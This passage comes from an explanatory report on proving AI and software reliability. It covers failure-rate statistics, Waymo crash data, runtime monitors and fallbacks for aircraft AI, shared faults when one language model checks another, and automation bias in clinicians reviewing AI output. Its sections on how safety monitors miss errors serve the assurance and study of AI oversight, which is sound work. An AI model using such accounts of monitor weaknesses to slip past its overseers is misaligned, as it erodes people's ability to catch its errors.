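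| Changes in behavior over time | Rerun a fixed set of tests after any change to the model, instructions or documents |
| Deliberate misuse | Search for attacks that work, then add them to the fixed set |

The framework also divides the product into three layers so a team can find where a failure arose. One layer filters inputs and outputs, another selects documents and writes the instructions to the model, and the third controls what users see and what the system records. If the assistant gives an outdated answer, for example, testers can check whether it retrieved the wrong document or misread the right one. For high-risk uses, Zhou recommends a shadow deployment, in which the assistant handles real questions but nobody acts on its answers.

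Rerunning the tests after every change is especially valuable when the hospital cannot control a supplier's updates to the model. Some of the automatic checks are crude. For example, software that looks for refusal phrases could pass an answer that declines to give a diagnosis and then gives one. Zhou accepts that experts must review the harder cases.

Zhou supports the framework with earlier research and experience from one clinical research product, but did not conduct a systematic review. The case study shows how to apply the tests but does not measure how many failures they prevent. A company could gather better evidence by planting known faults, such as a missing drug or an outdated document, and counting how many the tests catch. If they caught 45 of 50, the measured detection rate for those kinds of fault would be 90%.

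## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

After checking the data and the model, a company can run the finished system many times and count the failures. This gives the most direct evidence of how often the system fails, but measuring a low failure rate takes a very large number of runs.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a hospital tests the program that compares discharge letters with prescriptions. Testers give it n letters, each with a drug missing, and it catches every omission. If the program has the same probability p of missing each one, and one miss does not make another more likely, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect score 5 percent of the time comes from

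(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 letters without a miss, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 omissions. To claim fewer than 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 letters.

Here "95 percent confident" means that a program with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more would get a perfect score at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that the program is good enough also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

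A program can meet the limit and still fail the test. One that misses 1 in 2,000 omissions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of a perfect score on 3,000 letters. If it misses one, the hospital needs about 4,700 letters in total to make the same claim, and if it misses two, about 6,300. For a program to have a good chance of passing the first time, its miss rate has to be roughly a tenth of the limit.

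### What the rule assumes

The trials must be independent. If testers make 3,000 letters from the records of only 50 patients, the test may be closer to 50 trials than to 3,000, and 50 trials without failures support only a failure-rate limit of about 6 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives other reasons why failures cluster. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change, and an error can corrupt a program's memory so that later runs fail too. In the paper's worst-case analysis, a very long failure-free run can lower an assessor's confidence, unless that confidence was high enough to begin with. An unreliable car could also have a long failure-free run if the weather stayed good.

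The test cases must also represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. If the hospital's test letters all have short drug lists, 3,000 successes are little evidence about patients who take 15 drugs.

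The system must stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free runs since the last repair. On this view, a supplier that updates its model every month has to restart the count each time.

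Finally, the claim depends on testers noticing every failure. If they notice only one in 20, then 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 50, not 1 in 1,000. This matters especially for AI systems, whose wrong answers often look normal.

### One failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test flight software that may fail at most once in a billion 10-hour flights. Software that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate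 of the failure rate, so a useful estimate would take even longer.

The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, is ten times less strict. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating it would still take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. The limit is reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems and fleets fly for decades. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

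Butler and Finelli tested whether engineers could save time by measuring how quickly a program improves as its bugs are fixed, then extrapolating. Using data from six programs, they estimated that even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large IBM systems, according to Littlewood, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

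Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such extreme targets for complex software, even by combining testing with other evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Systems that engineers can test quickly

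There is an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Let K be the number of inputs per hour of use, R the time it takes to test one input, t the length of a flight in hours, and P the permitted probability of failure per flight. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure in testing as

T ≈ R × K × t / P.

If the target is still one failure in a billion 10-hour flights and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the total testing time depends heavily on how often the system receives an input.

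| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 16 months |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Engineers cannot choose K, and a flight control system needs at least about ten inputs per second. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic for them.

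The exception is more useful when the target is modest. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the claim that it met this limit. Littlewood reports that engineers ran extensive statistical tests on the software.

An X-ray tool also fits the exception, because a computer can process thousands of stored images in a day. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the program. For the X-ray tool, radiologists' time would probably limit the size of the test.

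### Why 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

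without a death. This is simply 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

This is the easiest version of the test, and a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of passing it. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer, the same power that trials of AI scribes usually aim for. The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. The human rate would also change in that time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

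Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common, with about 77 reported per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot establish a low death rate by test-driving before release, and that some uncertainty will remain even if they add simulations and other methods.

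### Giving credit for other evidence

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the different possible death rates, and then updates it with the road results. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact probabilities chosen.

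Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) deal with this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* by using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." The researchers then find the prior that agrees with this statement but gives the least support to the claim. For a test without deaths, this prior puts 90 percent of the probability on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and the other 10 percent on a car only just worse than them. Of all the unsafe cars, this one is the hardest to tell from a safe car because it would have the fewest deaths.

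Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence, ε the target death rate per mile and p the human rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95 percent gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
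| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | None |

The 69 million miles are a quarter of the RAND figure, and the difference comes entirely from the prior. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 percent confident does not need to test the car at all. A skeptical assessor needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. However many miles are driven, this prior can never support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers.

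The saving also disappears after a single death. By the same method, an assessor who started at 90 percent would then need about 1.6 billion miles in total. The statement allows that a good car may be almost perfect, in which case a death would be strong evidence that this car is not a good one. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible death rate at one in 10¹⁵ miles, and how many extra miles a death adds depends on that assumption.

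To justify 90 percent confidence before road testing, Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned software with a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers could verify this system by conventional methods, then check what share of similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Failure-free simulations could add to their confidence.

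This is a reasonable way to build a prior, but it is hard to see how it could justify such a strong belief about a new kind of car. A backup system has to detect a pedestrian before it can stop for one, and detecting pedestrians is the task that engineers cannot specify. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) call the justification of sufficiently strong priors "an unsolved problem".

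The method is more practical for modest targets. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that an inspection robot fails less than once in 10,000 miles and need to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. They would need about 830 miles without a failure instead of 3,000. Experience with similar robots could plausibly justify that prior, and if the engineers were wrong, driving the full 3,000 miles would not be expensive.

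### Failure records that leave out the type of failure

Conservative inference can still be too optimistic if the records are not detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some records include the type of each failure, while others show only that the monitor failed.

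Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then greatly change how much more testing is needed. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor does not know the type of failure, roughly 10 billion more correct decisions restore 95 percent confidence in the monitor. If the assessor does know it, restoring that confidence takes about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. With slightly weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

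The type of failure matters because a good monitor might almost never fail in one particular way. If nearly all of a good monitor's rare failures are false alarms, for example, then a missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor being assessed is not a good one. An assessor whose records list only "failure" lacks this evidence and could approve a monitor that they would have rejected after seeing the full record.

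Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who does not know the types of failure calculate the result for every possible combination and use the lowest. The thousandfold gap comes from worst-case priors and illustrative targets, so it measures how much confidence an assessor can guarantee, not how dangerous a real monitor is. A company can avoid the problem by recording the type of each failure, though this is sometimes difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to find out whether it was necessary.

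### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest published record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs a taxi service in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Per million miles, they were involved in 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas.

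These rounded rates hide how few crashes there were. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82 percent. If E is the expected number for human drivers, then

0.9482 × E = 55, so E ≈ 58,

and Waymo's cars had about 3.

An exact 95 percent Poisson interval accounts for chance in such a small count. The upper limit is 8.77 crashes, the average at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit is 0.62, the average at which three or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both limits by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 crashes per million miles. If the human benchmark is accurate, Waymo's cars have 85 to 99 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The same calculation gives narrower intervals for more common outcomes.

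| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent (79 to 85) |

The result for serious crashes is robust even though it rests on three cases. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so the true number could be higher. If it were six, the reduction would still be at least 77 percent. Chance could explain the difference only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high.

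Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human death rate. If all three were fatal, the limit would be about 2.9. The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes freeways and counts deaths instead of crashes. In either case, Waymo could not claim from these data alone that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

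Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Together with the low rate of serious injury, this makes a lower death rate plausible. But reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal a new type of fatal crash that only driverless cars would cause.

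### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it aims to measure its cars' effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

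People also do not report every crash, while Waymo must report even minor ones. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human benchmark, assuming that people do not report 32 percent of them to police. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in these crashes would be about 75 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious injuries, which probably makes its record look slightly worse by comparison.

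Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. The company replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The reduction in airbag deployments is similar to the reduction in injuries, which supports this reply.

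The data cover only streets in cities with little snow. Waymo excludes freeways from both its own record and the benchmark because its cars have not driven enough freeway miles. A regulator considering freeway service or a snowy city would therefore need other evidence.

Waymo also changed its software and hardware during the period, and the published rates combine all versions. The company correctly responds that recent miles make up most of the total, that researchers commonly combine versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the data would make the results less certain. But the rates are still an average of past versions, and a new version could be worse. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version was better than human drivers. It drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence within weeks or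 a few months, but only after putting the new version on the road.

Finally, Waymo is judging its own product. It bases its methods on papers in peer-reviewed journals, many of them by its own researchers, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant crash reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

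They counted 64 such crashes in driverless operation, 68 percent fewer per mile than for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure. Results for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco had 35 percent fewer.

This is valuable support because IIHS chose its own method, but the data are not fully independent. The crash reports came from the companies, and Waymo supplied the mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the current federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

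Before Waymo releases each version, it claims in its safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses these crash data only afterwards, to check whether its process for approving versions is working. It could not have used such data when it first had to decide whether to remove the human driver, because it had no driverless miles to count.

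## Showing that monitors, fallbacks and human reviewers catch errors

When testing alone cannot show that an AI system fails rarely enough, a company usually argues that a safeguard will catch its mistakes before they do harm. The number of errors that get through is

harmful errors = AI errors × share the safeguard misses.

Suppose an AI tool drafts 100,000 patient records, and 2 percent of them, or 2,000, contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of these errors misses 400, which leaves errors in 0.4 percent of all records. A second reviewer of equal skill would reduce the 400 to 80 if the two reviewers' misses were independent. But if the second reviewer catches only half of what the first one missed, 200 errors remain.

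Testers can measure the share of errors a safeguard misses by planting errors and counting how many it catches. Testing the AI and the safeguard separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than one record in a million goes out with a serious error. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly takes 3 million records without one. The hospital could instead show that the AI makes such an error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 records, and that a checking program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those errors. That would take only 3,000 AI records without a serious error and 3,000 planted errors that are all caught, although the hospital could then be only 90 percent confident that both claims hold, instead of 95 percent.

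The planted errors must be as hard to catch as the AI's own. If testers plant misspelled drug names but the AI's typical error is a plausible wrong dose, the measured miss rate will be too low.

### A simple checker and a safe fallback

Aircraft engineers often use a simple system to guard against failures in a complicated one. The NASA report *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) describes the usual design. A monitor watches the inputs and outputs of a complex function, such as a neural network. If it detects danger, a switch disconnects the complex function and a backup takes over. The backup may do less than the original, as long as it keeps the aircraft safe. Some military aircraft have such a system, which warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and, if the pilot does not respond, steers the aircraft away.

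Engineers can verify a simple monitor and backup by conventional means, but they still have to show several things about them.

Engineers can measure how often the monitor misses a danger by testing it with recorded or simulated failures across all the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. If the monitor and the network share a camera, fog can disable both, so Brat and Pai want the monitor to be as independent as possible of the system it monitors.

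False alarms matter too, because each one replaces a working system with a more limited one, and people learn to ignore frequent alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm in 1 in 100,000 checks, the crew will get one about every three hours. Brat and Pai accept that a higher false alarm rate may be tolerable when the danger is greater.

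The monitor must also react early enough for the backup to work. Engineers must add up the time needed to detect the problem, switch systems and recover, and compare the total with the time available. They must also verify that the backup can take over safely in every state where it might have to, because a backup that works in level flight may not work in a steep turn.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, describes safeguards for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's center line after touchdown. The system's failure could be catastrophic. Three cameras each feed a separate unit, in which a filter rejects unfamiliar images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading. If the three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management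 system signals a failure.

Whether ten cycles is soon enough depends on how long each cycle lasts. An aircraft rolling at 60 meters per second travels 60 meters in that time if each cycle lasts a tenth of a second, but 600 meters if a cycle lasts a full second. The announcement also does not correct the error by itself. Paul and colleagues consider one version of the system with a human who can override it and one without, and in the second the announcement helps only if another system can steer.

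The alarm also relies on the units disagreeing, so it cannot detect an error that all three share. The network in the report had a squared error four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, and night affects all three cameras. If all the units run this network, they could agree on a wrong position. The filter can prevent a wrong answer by rejecting an unfamiliar image, but this may leave the aircraft with no answer, which Paul and colleagues also count as a failure. They accept that the network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that was not in its training data, and that a later component may have to catch the error.

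Guidance for these designs is still developing. ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21*, an industry standard, explains how to use monitors and backups to limit the behavior of complex functions, including AI. Brat and Pai note that the standard allows functions that have not gone through the traditional development process, but they want companies to keep assuring the AI itself. By the formula, if the AI's error rate rises tenfold, so does the number of errors that get past a given safeguard, which supports their view. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report from June, assessed these monitors and plans for handling failures in flight. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

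### Why safeguards fail on the same cases

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of another, thoroughly tested version.

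The program versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others, and students at different universities made the same mistakes.

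Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one short program. They concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed their conclusion.

One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. This alone could leave 200 errors in the patient records example. Suppose each reviewer catches all of 1,200 easy errors but only half of 800 hard ones, which is 80 percent overall, and the reviewers never influence each other. The first reviewer misses 400 errors, all of them hard, and the second misses half of those. A third reviewer would leave 100 errors, whereas only 16 would remain if the reviewers' misses were statistically independent.

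Butler and Finelli show how much a safety claim can depend on the assumption that programs fail independently. They consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second, in a system that fails when at least two are wrong. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

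When failures are very rare, testing cannot show whether two programs fail independently. In another of their examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as if they failed independently, but engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, so they could easily conclude that the programs were independent.

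Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions of a program again because language models write programs cheaply. Versions written by the same model, or by models with similar training data, may well share faults. A hospital that uses one language model to check letters written by another has the same problem. It should measure how many of the writing model's errors the checking model catches, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

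### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Automation bias may also make human reviewers fail on the same cases as the AI, by leading them to accept answers they would have rejected on their own.

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) on some scans, and the researchers counted how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

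| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 percent | 20 percent | 63 percent | 23 percent |
| Moderate | 81 percent | 25 percent | 60 percent | 47 percent |
| High | 82 percent | 46 percent | 63 percent | 63 percent |

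Experience helped readers in both experiments but fully protected them only in the second, where each percentage comes from just 30 ratings. The mammography figures probably exaggerate the effect in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Part of the gap may also come from correct suggestions helping readers.

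People may also miss more problems when an AI system does not flag them. *Augmentation or erosion* describes another experiment, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and its cases included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it supports the concern that radiologists may read X-rays less carefully when the triage tool has not flagged them.

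Language models can mislead doctors in the same way, even when using them is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

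In one trial, physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in half of their cases scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and it was probably larger on the cases that contained errors. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so such training is not sufficient protection. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

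Reviewers may also notice an error and still act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, residents sometimes received wrong risk estimates. They still classified some of these cases correctly, but in 19.4 percent of those, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A test of human review should therefore measure the final decision, not just whether the reviewer recognized the error.

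These results may not be typical of all clinical work. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert, so replacing the AI with a colleague would not remove the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

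### When people and AI do better together

AI can still improve a doctor's overall performance. Besides the MASAI results, *Augmentation or erosion* cites two randomized trials of software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 percent when they didn't. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

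Results for open-ended diagnosis are weaker. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

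*Augmentation or erosion* suggests that the difference may depend on how easily a doctor can check the answer. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot the software has marked, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. It also reports that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. For discharge letters, a link from each drug to its entry in the prescription may therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the model included it.

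A better average does not show that people catch the AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of X-ray reading, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the average gain would be

0.95 × 13.4 − 0.05 × 4.8 ≈ 12.5 points.

A hospital would have good reason to use such a tool, but it could not describe the readers as a safeguard against the AI's errors, because on the cases the AI got wrong, they did worse after seeing its answer than before. Students did worse still, losing 9.6 points on those cases.

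Reviewers may do better when they are shown how reliable an AI's advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a colored rating of each answer, based on the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

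This is promising, but testing with planted errors may overstate how well the method works. Other models can probably recognize an error a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves. A hospital would need to repeat the test with errors ChatGPT made on its own.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without AI, both to recognize its errors and to take over if it fails. Regular use of AI might weaken that ability. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the main direct evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centers. The researchers looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centers introduced AI with those from the three months after.

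Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study does not establish that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after it was introduced may have differed from earlier patients. Seasonal variation or a general trend could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last, and the result may not apply to other specialties.

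Even so, a hospital should take the possibility seriously. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the share of errors caught by the reviewer of the 100,000 records fell by the same proportion, from 80 percent to 63 percent, about 740 serious errors would remain instead of 400.

### Evidence that a human reviewer works

A company that relies on "a human in the loop" should show how many errors that person catches under real working conditions. The most direct method is to plant errors in routine work. They should resemble the AI's errors, including omissions, and reviewers should not know which records contain them. If a reviewer misses a planted error, software must remove it before the record reaches anyone else.

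Planted errors also have to be rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when a list contains more cancers than usual. Reviewers who see more errors than usual may likewise become more alert. Planting 200 errors among the 100,000 records would raise the share of records with an error only from 2 to 2.2 percent. If reviewers caught 160 of the planted errors, the hospital could estimate the catch rate at 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74 to 85.

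The test must also use a realistic workload. If a careful check takes five minutes, 100,000 records require more than 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time doctors. A hospital that tests reviewers with five minutes per record but then gives them one minute has not measured how many errors they catch in practice. It should also run the test at the end of long shifts and on busy days, because fatigue and interruptions make people less vigilant.

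Reviewers also need the authority and the means to reject a draft. A doctor who rejects one has to write the record by hand, and is less likely to do so if the schedule leaves no time for it. The hospital can test the whole process by planting errors that warrant rejection and checking whether the reviewer stops the record. If an agent orders tests or changes prescriptions, those actions must wait until the reviewer has approved them.

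Finally, the hospital has to keep measuring how well reviewers catch errors, because their trust in the AI may grow and their skills may fade. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes tracking how often clinicians override the AI and regularly testing their performance without it, though nobody has yet shown that these measures predict safety. If the override rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, because an improvement in the AI would not explain reviewers missing more of them.

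Small samples can hide a decline, however. Two hundred planted errors a year is about 17 a month, and reviewers who catch 14 of 17 could have a true catch rate from 59 to 94 percent. The hospital would have to combine several months' results or plant more errors for a more precise estimate. It should also decide beforehand what catch rate is too low and how it will respond, such as by adding a second reviewer or returning to handwritten records. Staff who may have to write records by hand need regular practice.

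## Evidence that personal data is protected

An AI tool that drafts accurate discharge letters can still reveal a patient's HIV status to a stranger. Some safety checks increase this risk, because testing, monitoring and review all require patients' records. A hospital therefore has to gather evidence that the data is protected at every point in the system. For example, even if a model has memorized nothing about any patient, its supplier may keep a copy of every prompt.

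| Where the data goes | What a supplier might promise | What someone could demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model contains no personal data | Tests for memorized records, or a mathematical limit on what the model can retain |
| Prompts | Nobody will train a model on them | The model runs on the hospital's own computers, and network records show that no prompts leave |
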